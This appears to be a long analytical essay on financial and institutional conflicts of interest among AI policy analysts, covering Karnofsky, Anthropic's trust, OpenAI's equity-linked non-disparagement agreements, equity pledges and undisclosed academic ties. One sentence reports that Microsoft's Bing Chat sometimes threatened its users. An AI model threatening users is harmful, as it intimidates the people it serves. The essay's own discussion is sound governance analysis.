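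One questioner pointed out that Open Philanthropy, under Karnofsky's leadership, decided in 2017 to generally stop publishing "relationship disclosures" about its grants. His openness about his marriage was therefore more a personal habit than an institutional rule, and others in his position could choose not to disclose.

The pledge reduces the household's stake, but a percentage does not put a ceiling on what the couple keeps. Investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion in January 2025 and at $965 billion in May 2026, about sixteen times as much. If someone held the same fraction of the company throughout and pledged 80% of it, the unpledged fifth would have been worth

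0.20 × (965 ÷ 60) ≈ 3.2

times as much in May 2026 as the entire stake had been worth in January 2025. (New share issues dilute existing holders, so the true multiple would be somewhat lower.) A donor may also care a great deal about the charities that will receive the other 80%, in which case she still has a reason to want the price to rise.

### Carnegie and the question of selling

In April 2024 Karnofsky became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky 2024) that he no longer did much grantmaking, and that confusion about his role in Open Philanthropy's funding decisions had become a significant problem, especially given his marriage. He remained on Open Philanthropy's board. At Carnegie he would study which AI capabilities could raise the risk of a global catastrophe, how to catch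 early warning signs of them, and what protections those capabilities required.

The change of job made Karnofsky's conflict less severe in one respect. He pointed out that he would have no authority over grants, or over any significant resources apart from his own time and his ability to make arguments. Readers can reject a paper's arguments more easily than grant applicants can escape a funder's decision.

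The biography on the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Holden Karnofsky* page ended by stating that Karnofsky was married to the president of Anthropic and had financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. It gave no amounts and didn't mention the pledge, but it disclosed enough to show readers which conclusions need checking.

Adam Scholl, commenting on Karnofsky's announcement, found the conflict, if anything, more alarming in someone who might influence national policy. He guessed that Karnofsky was among the people who would personally lose the most money if AI development paused, perhaps even in the top ten. He asked whether Karnofsky was worried about this or doing anything about it, such as trying to turn the equity into cash.

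The top ten was only a guess, but Scholl's example was a good one. Investors pay for Anthropic's shares largely because they expect its future models to be better and earn more, and a pause would directly undermine that expectation.

Karnofsky replied that his wife did not currently plan to sell all her equity, and gave three reasons. The first was that the decision was hers. The second was that the shares carried important voting rights, so selling or donating all of them could affect how Anthropic was governed. Finally, he doubted that a full sale would do much about his real or perceived conflict, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to a company's president. He wrote that he had a significant conflict that wasn't going away, and that people would have to decide how to weigh it "while considering arguments and analysis on the merits".

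He could not sell his wife's property. That explains why the conflict continued, but it doesn't settle whether he should have worked on the subject during that time.

The voting rights were a serious consideration in 2024 but probably matter less now. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company listed its shares, the seven co-founders would together control one special share that has no economic value but carries just over half the votes on most matters. A co-founder could now apparently sell ordinary shares without giving up much influence.

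A critic could answer his point about marriage by saying that if nothing short of divorce would make him impartial, he should stay away from the subject altogether. He was also too quick to treat the equity as a detail. Loyalty to a spouse and a very large fortune are separate pressures, and giving up the fortune would remove one of them. Many people in Washington have a spouse in a senior job, but few of them stand to lose as much from a single policy.

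Karnofsky's policy positions are the best evidence in his favour. He had said publicly that if it were all up to him, the world would pause AI development. He also believed that almost all the measures he advocated would reduce the value of his wife's shares, if they affected it at all. People generally deserve more trust when they argue against their own financial interest. But his belief about the shares was a forecast by someone with a conflict of interest, and he acknowledged that it would not reassure everyone.

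Karnofsky's main project makes the forecast hard to judge. He promoted responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to having protections ready before its models become dangerous, or to pausing until it has them. Anthropic already had such a policy, so if governments required something similar of everyone, it might cost Anthropic less than competitors that had to start from nothing. But Karnofsky also wrote that regulation would be necessary, and that it should almost certainly end up stricter than what companies impose on themselves.

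Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, nine months after starting at Carnegie, to work on its responsible scaling policy and other safety planning. The company did not announce the hiring. He updated his LinkedIn profile, and Anthropic confirmed the move when Mathews and Goldman reported it in February.

The new job is not evidence that he slanted his research at Carnegie. Defenders of his position could even welcome it, since he took his knowledge to a place that could use it, and anyone who sees his job title can now see the conflict. But people who read his Carnegie biography in 2024 learned only about the ties he had then. They would not have known that he would soon be working on safety commitments, a subject he was writing about, for his wife's company.

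### How Anthropic's trust works

Serving on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust seems to offer an analyst the access without the money. The trust has five seats. Its power to elect and remove directors comes from Class T, a special class of Anthropic stock that pays nothing. The number of directors it can elect rose as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. By October 2026 it could elect four of the seven, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026).

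The trustees also advise the directors and management. Anthropic wanted them to focus on long-range matters, such as whether its leaders had an incentive to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than race to be first to market. It did not expect them to interfere in ordinary commercial decisions.

The arrangement depends on the rule that trustees cannot own equity. Trustees who owned shares would have the same financial interest as the stockholders they are supposed to balance, so giving them separate votes would have little point.

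Independence from the company is harder to arrange. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees now choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by the trust's legal designers, says the aim is to give trustees a degree of independence while maintaining "a close working relationship" between company and trust. A trustee who fell out with Anthropic might find that relationship difficult, even without owning shares.

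### The think-tank leaders who joined it

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a LessWrong post, reports that Jason Matheny of RAND, one of the trust's first trustees in 2023, left that December because of a potential or apparent conflict of interest. He had no equity to sell and his seat was public, so he had already done what defenders of disclosure ask, but he still had to choose between the trust and his job.

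His choice makes sense for someone who runs a research institution. If an ordinary analyst has a tie, a colleague can take over the affected work. But a chief executive influences which subjects the institution studies, whom it hires and what it tells its funders. He can disclose his tie in his own articles, but his staff will write most of the institution's papers, and they know about the tie too. An analyst with no tie to Anthropic might hesitate to criticise it if her boss helps choose its directors.

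Richard Fontaine joined the trust in 2025 while running the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and he still held both positions in October 2026. When Anthropic announced his appointment, he said his conversations with its leaders had made clear that the company "takes these challenges seriously". When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of Carnegie, was appointed, he praised the leadership's "genuine commitment" to thinking about the effects of its work. New appointees usually say such things, but both men were publicly endorsing a company that their own analysts might have to assess.

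Anthropic named the trustees' employers in its announcements, so these ties were public. But people who read a think tank's report on AI may not read Anthropic's news page. To inform those readers, the notice has to appear with the analysis, including on reports by staff with no tie of their own. Carnegie's note about Karnofsky's marriage was on its own website, but it covered only one scholar. An institution whose president is a trustee would need a notice on all its work about AI companies.

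Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026, having already announced that he would leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford University to lead two programmes. Instead, on 4 August, Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). He now runs its policy work and its relations with governments. His Stanford plans suggest that he was not seeking a company job when he joined the trust, but Anthropic mentioned no waiting period between the two roles.

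A strict ban would also exclude experienced people such as Cuéllar. He had been a justice of California's Supreme Court and had co-led the state's working group on frontier AI models, so he knew both the law and the policy debate. It would be hard to find someone with that background who did not also answer to another institution.

Still, the trust seems able to find capable members without relying on sitting think-tank presidents. In October 2026, with Cuéllar's seat still empty, its members were Fontaine, the health executive Neil Buddy Shah, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Only Fontaine was running a policy institute, although Bernanke is a fellow at one, the Brookings Institution.

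### What the share-offering filing says about the trust

How much a trustee's conflict matters depends partly on how much power the trust has over Anthropic. If the trust is powerful, its trustees learn and influence a lot, but they also share responsibility for the company's conduct. They have less to defend if it has little power, but the argument that policy needs their inside experience is also weaker.

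Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026 describes the trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees" whose chosen directors will make up a majority of the board. According to the filing, however, the co-founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Other employees receive stock that can vote only on certain limited matters. The trust's own stock carries no votes on matters that go to stockholders generally.

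The trust can lose its one-seat majority if a single seat is vacant. When loops described the board in early October, one of the trust's four seats was empty. If the remaining directors had split according to who elected them, the vote would have been three to three and the chief executive would have broken the tie, though directors do not have to vote in blocs.

The trust's opponents could also overrule it. In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and presented this as a safeguard for an untested design. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but pointed out that investors could terminate the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the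 trust. He expected the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stayed, and the trust to take over after that. He also thought the trust looked like a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

For years, outsiders could not read the agreement that governs the trust, and it was still not public as of early October 2026. Its details mattered to anyone assessing a think-tank leader's second job, but a reader who knew that Fontaine was a trustee could not look up exactly what he had agreed to do. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque and reported that it could block some company decisions. The 2023 announcement had mentioned only a right to be notified about certain actions.

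Neither the trustees nor Anthropic's directors have publicly faced the hardest part of their job. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). If a legislature proposed a rule that would help the public but badly hurt Anthropic, a think-tank president on the trust would have to advise the company about it while his own staff advised the legislature.

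### Policy research inside a company

The argument from access is strongest for researchers who work at the companies. Anthropic brought about 30 of them together in the Anthropic Institute, which combines its economics researchers, its Societal Impacts team and its Frontier Red Team. The red team looks for dangerous capabilities in Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* reported that co-founder Jack Clark would lead the institute. Early recruits included the economist Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Zoe Hitzig, previously at OpenAI.

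The Institute promised to publish information that outsiders could not collect themselves. In a May 2026 agenda, Anthropic committed the Institute to more detailed and frequent releases of the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Anthropic's models and how this affects jobs. The Institute would also publish details of how much AI tools had sped up Anthropic's own work. Anthropic expected the Institute to influence the company's decisions, for example by persuading it to share data it would otherwise keep private.

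Honest answers to a few of the agenda's questions could go against Anthropic's interests. One is whether companies or governments could slow the spread of AI through particular sectors, the way central banks restrain inflation, and whether the public would clearly benefit. If the answer is yes, Anthropic might sell less. Another is who should be able to slow AI research that has begun to accelerate itself. The agenda suggests governments and companies, and Anthropic, which employs the Institute's staff, is one such company.

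Everyone who reads the Institute's work knows who pays for it. The problem is that they can't see the work it doesn't publish.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

OpenAI's economic researchers had similar access. They began on Miles Brundage's team, which studied how ready the world was for very capable AI. Fortune (2024) reported that when he left in October 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team and moved the economists elsewhere in the company. One of the economists, Tom Cunningham, co-wrote research on how people use ChatGPT, work that would be difficult to do from outside.

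Cunningham left in September 2025. WIRED later reported, citing four people who spoke anonymously, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from the team. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces the article's opening. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* names estimates of how many jobs AI might replace as an example of the findings at issue. In a farewell message to colleagues, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

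OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. It pointed out that it had hired a chief economist and was studying how people use AI, as well as AI's benefits and wider effects on society. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had urged OpenAI to act as a responsible leader and "take agency for outcomes", in the words of Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, a summary of WIRED's article. A company that helps cause job losses arguably should do more than count them, but an official planning unemployment insurance needs the count whether or not OpenAI has a solution.

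Both accounts could be true, since a team can take on more subjects while its managers grow reluctant to publish bad news about one of them. WIRED's sources were anonymous and may have shared Cunningham's frustrations, and no withheld study has become public to settle the matter. But an economist who resigns over limits on publication gives up a well-paid job, which makes his complaint more credible.

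If the allegation is right, judging arguments on their merits is not enough. A company's economists might complete ten sound studies, five finding that AI destroys jobs and five that it creates them. If the company published all five encouraging studies but only one of the discouraging ones, each published study would withstand close scrutiny, yet readers would see a five-to-one split instead of an even one. The economists' affiliation might make readers suspect that something was missing, but they couldn't tell what, or how far to adjust.

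A fixed publication schedule would help with this. If the Anthropic Economic Index comes out regularly and covers the same measures each time, outsiders will notice when an edition is late or a table disappears. Releasing the underlying data would help even more, because economists with no tie to the company could then draw the discouraging conclusions themselves. The Institute has said it will share data with outside researchers. Anthropic has also published a review of worker retraining programmes that one of its staff wrote with an independent researcher, David Roodman, though a co-author can vouch only for the study he worked on.

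The trustees could in principle protect the Institute from pressure. They helped develop its agenda and expect to use its findings, and Anthropic has said that Bernanke will contribute to its economic research. But nothing in the agenda allows them to overrule a decision to withhold a study.

Cunningham now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. He studies how to measure those capabilities and models what could happen if AI systems improved themselves. Policymakers can still draw on his training and his experience of OpenAI, but when he left they lost an economist who could study ChatGPT's users from inside the company. OpenAI decides how much its remaining economists may publish about those users.

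## The case for selling shares and giving up company roles first

People who favour divestment think that telling readers about a tie comes too late to protect the analyst's judgement, so she should sell her shares and leave any company post before she starts writing about the industry. They can hold this view without thinking that analysts with ties are dishonest, as long as they believe that even honest people misjudge things when the evidence is unclear and a lot of their own money is at stake.

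Nobody can yet reliably measure how dangerous a new AI model is, or how much a given precaution would help. Suppose an analyst who owns shares in an AI company concludes that the chance of its new model helping a terrorist build a biological weapon is between 1% and 10%. If she writes 2%, she hasn't lied, and no colleague can prove her wrong. But she could have defended 8% just as well, and that might have supported a rule delaying the model by a year. Her shares can affect which number seems reasonable to her, even if she believes everything she writes.

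Shares are also one of the few sources of bias that a person can get rid of. An analyst can't forget her training or drop her friends to reassure readers, but she can sell her shares once she is free to, and have a dated record to prove it. That record is useful because most people who rely on policy research have never met its author. If she keeps the shares and promises that they don't affect her, readers have to trust her judgement, which the shares give them reason to doubt.

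The sale has to come first because a planned sale makes the conflict worse until it goes through. An analyst who intends to sell in March has more reason than usual in February to avoid publishing anything that might lower the price. Supporters apply the same reasoning to company roles. Jason Matheny left Anthropic's trust within months because of a potential conflict with running RAND, and on this view he should have chosen between the two roles before joining the trust.

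### How OpenAI used equity to keep former staff quiet

Shares can give a company a hold over people who no longer work for it. On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it, according to a passage from the Vox report quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

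Vested equity is supposed to belong to the employee, and at OpenAI it often made up most of a person's expected pay. OpenAI told departing employees in termination letters that they had 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep it. In at least two cases, the company sent exit documents that expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing could affect their equity.

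Another former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and warned instead that he would be shut out of future share sales. This was nearly as serious in practice, because OpenAI's shares had no public market and, under its own documents, the company could decide who took part in the sales it arranged. He would still have owned the shares, but he might have had to wait years to get any money for them.

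Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo reported that leaked documents suggested otherwise, because he and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. Altman had signed the April 2023 founding documents of the company that held staff equity, and they contained several such clauses, though his signature doesn't prove that he read them closely. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier.

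This episode is the best evidence that disclosure can fail even when the analyst is willing. Suppose someone left OpenAI in 2023, signed the agreement, joined a think tank and wrote a paper on how AI companies test their models. She could have told readers that she used to work at OpenAI and owned its shares, but not what they most needed to know, which is that she had promised never to criticise the company and might lose her savings if she did.

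Selling her shares would have helped her only in part. OpenAI could no longer have used them to threaten her, but her promise would still have bound her. She also could not have sold them without OpenAI's cooperation.

OpenAI backed down within a week. On 23 May it told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove the ban on criticism from its exit paperwork and to release former staff from it unless the ban was mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had said only that it did not intend to enforce the old agreements, which is weaker than revoking them.

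The message also left OpenAI in control of the share sales. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change. This would reassure someone who had moved to a competitor more than someone who had published a critical report, because the statement doesn't mention critics.

Former staff can worry about their equity even when nobody has threatened it. In July 2026 Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started his own company, told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing about" what would happen to his locked-up shares, which were a huge part of his net worth. He suspected most of his former colleagues didn't dwell on theirs because they were busy working. If he is right, equity may influence people who have left more than people who stayed.

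### What Daniel Kokotajlo risked

The agreements became public largely because Daniel Kokotajlo would not sign one. He had worked on governance at OpenAI since 2022 and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it tried to build AI smarter than humans. He and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise OpenAI later mattered more than the shares. He estimated that the shares made up at least 85% of the family's net worth, and press reports valued them at about $2 million.

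He expected to lose the shares, but after OpenAI changed its policy he confirmed that he still had them. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined, which limited what he could say.

In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former AI company employees published a letter asking the companies to let staff warn the public about risks. They wanted a commitment that no company would punish such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit". The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, thought the letter was a serious error. He objected mainly to its request that companies not retaliate against staff who made confidential information public after other channels had failed. He added that employees had always been free to voice concerns about AI risk, with their leaders' support, as long as they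 kept the company's secrets.

Most of the former employees who came under the same pressure as Kokotajlo signed. His refusal shows that a person can face an enormous financial loss and still act on his judgement, and someone who favours disclosure could cite it. But a think tank writing a rule for its staff has to plan for what most people do.

Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress and makes recommendations to US policymakers. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed him in 2025, estimated that about a million people had visited the website for the project's scenario *AI 2027* within weeks. As of December 2026, the AI Futures Project says on its website that he used to work at OpenAI. It names the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a main funder, along with a major individual donor whom it doesn't identify. On its blog, it adds that he quit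 because he had lost confidence in OpenAI.

Neither page mentions whether he still owns OpenAI shares. He may well have sold them, but readers have a reason to ask, because a forecast of superhuman AI within a few years could raise the price investors will pay for OpenAI, and a recommendation to restrict AI companies could lower it. One sentence would answer them. It is odd that his current holdings are harder to find out than what he was prepared to lose in 2024.

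### Hendrycks and Brundage cut their ties

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce the risks of AI. In 2024 he also had a stake in Gray Swan, a startup that sells AI safety services. His organisation was backing a California bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most powerful models take safety precautions and hire outside auditors. Critics argued that the bill would create customers for companies like Gray Swan, and Hendrycks gave up his equity.

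His conflict gave him a reason to support regulation, while the usual worry is that shares will turn an analyst against it. Giving up the stake took away the critics' easiest argument, so anyone who thought the bill was bad had to explain what was wrong with it. It didn't prove that he had been impartial when his organisation drew up its position. He would have been better placed if he had given up the stake before the critics complained.

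When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, worry about bias was one of several reasons he gave. He also wanted to work on industry-wide problems, and he thought some of that research would have more influence if it came from outside a company. He wanted more freedom to publish as well, because OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to write about everything he considered important.

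He later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes independent audits of AI developers. It would have little credibility if the companies facing audits paid for it. At its launch, the institute reported donations from current and former employees of leading AI companies, but specified that these donors were not executives. That distances the institute from the people who run the companies, but an engineer's donation may well come from selling company shares.

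### The argument over Joe Carlsmith's equity

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models and the document that describes how they should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future at 10% or more, and said he thought no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. Anthropic had agreed that he could keep writing about AI in general without its approval. He also planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see his shares in it lose value, but he acknowledged that some risk of distorted incentives would remain.

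One reader asked why he felt comfortable taking equity at all. The reader thought that anyone who assesses a model should, as a basic precaution, make sure they won't lose huge sums if they find that further training or release would be unsafe. Ideally, the reader thought, people who influence such assessments would also sell their shares in other AI companies, but this was less urgent because employees have much more influence over their own company's value than over other companies'.

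Another Anthropic employee defended holding equity, partly because of the good that the money could do. This employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity and expected to donate most of the rest, but had not yet had a chance to sell any. Anthropic also matched such gifts, adding three dollars for every dollar that relatively early employees pledged, on up to half of their equity.

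A pledge reduces what the employee personally stands to lose, but it can increase the total amount that depends on the share price. Take an early employee with $1 million in shares who pledges half, and assume that the company makes its matching gift in shares too. Charities will receive

$500,000 + 3 × $500,000 = $2,000,000,

and she keeps $500,000. If the share price falls by 10%, she loses $50,000 and her charities lose $200,000. Without the pledge she would have lost $100,000 and the charities nothing. Someone who cares mostly about her own comfort has a smaller conflict than before. Someone who cares a great deal about the charities may have a larger one.

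The employee accepted that pledged money could still cause bias, but argued that selling would barely reduce it. Other Anthropic staff held far more equity and would give to similar causes, so even after selling, the employee would have "99% as much" charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed. That may well be true, but it is an uncomfortable defence because it implies that other people who favour the same causes, including people who own no shares, would see those causes lose money if Anthropic did badly.

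The employee also said they had never noticed the shares affecting their decisions, even when they argued inside Anthropic for something that would cost the company money. Friends, colleagues and a secure, high-status job seemed to them to be far stronger influences. Another reader replied that people are not aware of everything that affects their decisions, which fits the research on small gifts that the National Academies committee cited. The employee agreed that outsiders might reasonably be unconvinced.

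That exchange shows why supporters of divestment don't want public trust to depend on self-assessment. The employee was candid and may have been completely right, but a stranger couldn't check. The point about friends and colleagues is probably correct too. It is a reason to worry about those influences as well, but it doesn't explain why anyone should keep shares they could sell.

A policy analyst gets little support from a further argument for keeping equity, which is that a warning sounds more convincing from someone who will lose money if people listen. She writes mainly for outsiders, and many people believe that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business, so they would not see her warning as a sacrifice. One participant thought the argument might work inside a company, where colleagues own the same shares and know how much money a delay would cost.

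Carlsmith conceded that the conflict was real and that refusing the equity would remove much of it, although a salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble. But the sum was too large for him to turn down casually. He wanted to donate, help his family, perhaps raise children and pay for his own projects. He decided to accept the equity for now and to reconsider as he learned more about the job. Waiting may make it harder to refuse, because by then he will have colleagues he likes and perhaps much more money to give up.

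He also pointed out that if safety staff had to refuse equity and got nothing in return, they would earn much less than colleagues who make the models more powerful, and some talented people would choose the better-paid work. A company could avoid this, and still remove most of the financial conflict, by paying safety staff the same total in cash. A think tank can't easily do the same. It could never afford to pay a new recruit what her old shares are worth, so it would have to ask her to sell them.

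### When a forecast becomes an investment

Leopold Aschenbrenner also turned down OpenAI's exit terms. He worked on its Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than humans, until OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak that he disputes. By his account, which Zvi summarises, OpenAI fired him just before his first equity was due to vest. It offered him the equity, worth close to $1 million, if he signed the exit documents, and he refused.

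That June he published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay in which he predicted that AI systems would be able to do AI research by 2027 and could then improve very quickly. He also argued that the United States needed to guard against the use of AI by countries such as China and Russia. Soon afterwards he founded a hedge fund, named it after the essay and invested in public and private AI companies. At its peak in July 2026 the fund managed about $45 billion.

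His fund gave him a conflict of interest that didn't depend on a tie to OpenAI. If investors believe a forecast of rapid AI progress, they buy shares in the companies that will supply it. The price rises, and a fund that already owns those shares makes money whether or not the forecast is correct. The essay came before the fund, so the fund's holdings can't have shaped it. But any revision he has made to his forecast since then has also changed the case for his own investments.

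Some people would trust him more because of the fund, since an investor who backs his own prediction has shown that he means it. This is the kind of costly signal that Helen Toner and her co-authors described, but a sincere analyst can still be biased. In July 2026 the fund lost about $35 billion, nearly four-fifths of its peak value, when AI infrastructure investments fell sharply and its borrowing magnified the losses. It had to sell all of its publicly traded shares. The losses show how expensive it could have been for him to announce, that June, that progress was slower than he had expected. They don't refute a prediction about 2027, since a short fall in prices can ruin an investor who borrows heavily, even if he is right about the decade.

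A rule that required analysts to sell only their shares in a former employer would miss this kind of conflict. But analysts could not follow a rule against owning anything that rises with AI, because ordinary index funds and pensions now hold a lot of technology shares. Carlsmith's critic could treat shares in other companies as minor because company staff mostly influence their own firm. But policy analysts write about laws that affect the whole industry, so how much of their wealth depends on AI matters more than which company issued the shares.

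### What selling costs, and what it can't remove

An analyst who sold $100,000 of Anthropic shares in January 2025 would have missed a gain of roughly $1.5 million by May 2026, judging by the valuations investors gave the company and ignoring the effect of newly issued shares. Not all of that $1.5 million would be a cost of a rule requiring her to sell, because she would have received a fair price on the day, less tax. But analysts who expect AI to transform the economy tend to think the market price is too low. A strict rule would therefore put off many of the people who take the technology most seriously, and the people most willing to accept it might be those who are already rich.

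Some analysts can't sell their shares yet because they are waiting for OpenAI to arrange a sale or for Anthropic's resale restrictions to end. They could sign a binding commitment to sell on the first permitted date and stay away from work that affects the company until then. This is a reasonable substitute if the wait is a few months, but if it is several years, staying away from that work would mean giving up their careers.

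Even a complete sale doesn't change her friendships or beliefs. Holden Karnofsky doubted that selling his wife's equity would help much while he was married to Anthropic's president. Aschenbrenner married the chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive in August 2026, and no sale by his fund would change that. Selling may not satisfy critics either. The AI researcher Collin Burns reportedly sold his shares and was still removed from his post.

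Owning no shares in one company can also give a misleading impression of independence. Sam Altman has no equity in OpenAI, which paid him $76,001 in 2024. But he is worth about $3.1 billion, according to Fortune (2026), partly through investments in other companies, including the nuclear fusion firm Helion. Helion hopes to sell electricity, so it would presumably benefit from a boom in data centres.

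Analysts who have sold all their shares still need funding, and that money may also come from AI shares. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's AI agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next wave of AI safety funding, which she put at $40 billion a year, depended on two AI companies listing their shares. One of them, Anthropic, has since done so. A researcher at a nonprofit that hopes for some of this money may own no shares, but her next contract could depend on Anthropic's share price.

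## Critics who say company ties weaken calls for regulation

Some critics think that company ties push AI policy towards fewer and later rules. They argue first that companies gain from delay. Suppose a testing law would cost a developer $50 million a year (an invented figure). If legislators spend three more years studying the matter, the developer saves $150 million, even if they then pass the law and everyone agrees it was needed. The company can therefore benefit from keeping the question open without convincing anyone that its products are safe.

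Lobbyists aren't very good at persuading legislators that the need for AI regulation is still an open question, because legislators know who pays them. A professor who says the evidence is still too thin to justify regulation is more persuasive. She may be sincere, and she may be right, since evidence about the risks of AI often is thin. But if she owns shares in an AI company, she may gain when legislators take her advice, and they may not know about her shares.

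Waiting for evidence can also favor the companies, because they hold so much of it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) recall Microsoft's Bing Chat, a chatbot released in February 2023 that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. They also quote legal guidance warning companies that if an engineer describes a possible design flaw in an email, an opposing lawyer may later show it to a jury. If legislators can't act without evidence, companies have even more reason to withhold it.

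### Seventeen academics and their companies

The main example in *Pitfalls* is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a short article by seventeen academics (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". The article is dated 24 September 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Dan Hendrycks's organisation supported. Newsom vetoed the bill five days later and also called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

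The newsletter Transformer noted that year that academics, executives and politicians were all suddenly making similar demands for evidence-based policy, and that many of them opposed SB 1047 and doubted that AI could ever cause a catastrophe.

The seventeen authors listed only their universities and research institutes as affiliations. Casper and colleagues found that five also had ties to for-profit companies. Joelle Pineau was vice-president of AI research at Meta. The other four had co-founded companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together.ai), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl). Future AI regulation might affect any of these companies, and the critics thought a policymaker who knew about the ties might read the article very differently. They called it a red flag that the demand for more evidence came partly from people with "conveniently hidden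 industry ties".

"Conveniently hidden" goes too far, because it implies a motive for which the critics offer no evidence. People who found companies don't usually keep it secret, and academics often sign with their university without thinking about it. But the omission mattered even if nobody intended it, because a legislator's assistant with an afternoon to read up on SB 1047 wouldn't look up seventeen CVs.

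### How the authors responded

In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had "unlisted affiliations" and that the article reflected only their personal views. They did not name the people or companies involved. This disclosure is close to useless, because readers can only suspect all seventeen authors or ignore the matter.

They do not appear to have published a direct reply to *Pitfalls*, which thanks two of them, Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, for discussions. But in July 2025 all seventeen, with three new co-authors, published an expanded version of their own work in a scientific journal, and this time they declared their interests by name. The declaration covered Li, Stoica and Liang, and included ties that *Pitfalls* had not mentioned: Sanjeev Arora worked part-time at Meta, Yejin Choi was a consultant to the chipmaker Nvidia, and Sanmi Koyejo had co-founded the company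 Virtue AI, where Song also worked. It listed nothing for Pineau or Varoquaux.

Across the two lists, nine of the original seventeen had a company tie at some point, not five, though some of the ties may have begun after the first article appeared. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the new co-authors, declared a seat on the board of Inflection AI and joined Anthropic's trust about six months later.

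In the expanded version, the authors also responded to part of the critics' argument. They acknowledged that people had used calls for evidence to justify inaction, gave tobacco and fossil fuels as examples, and cited *Pitfalls*. They recommended that governments require the major AI companies to publish more about their safety practices. The group had declared more company ties than its critics had found, and it was now calling more firmly for regulation.

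### Whether the missing declaration weakens the argument

Leaving out the ties was a fault whether or not the article was right, because readers need to know which claims to check. But a full declaration in 2024 would not have made a weak argument stronger, and anyone who rejects the article still has to explain what is wrong with it.

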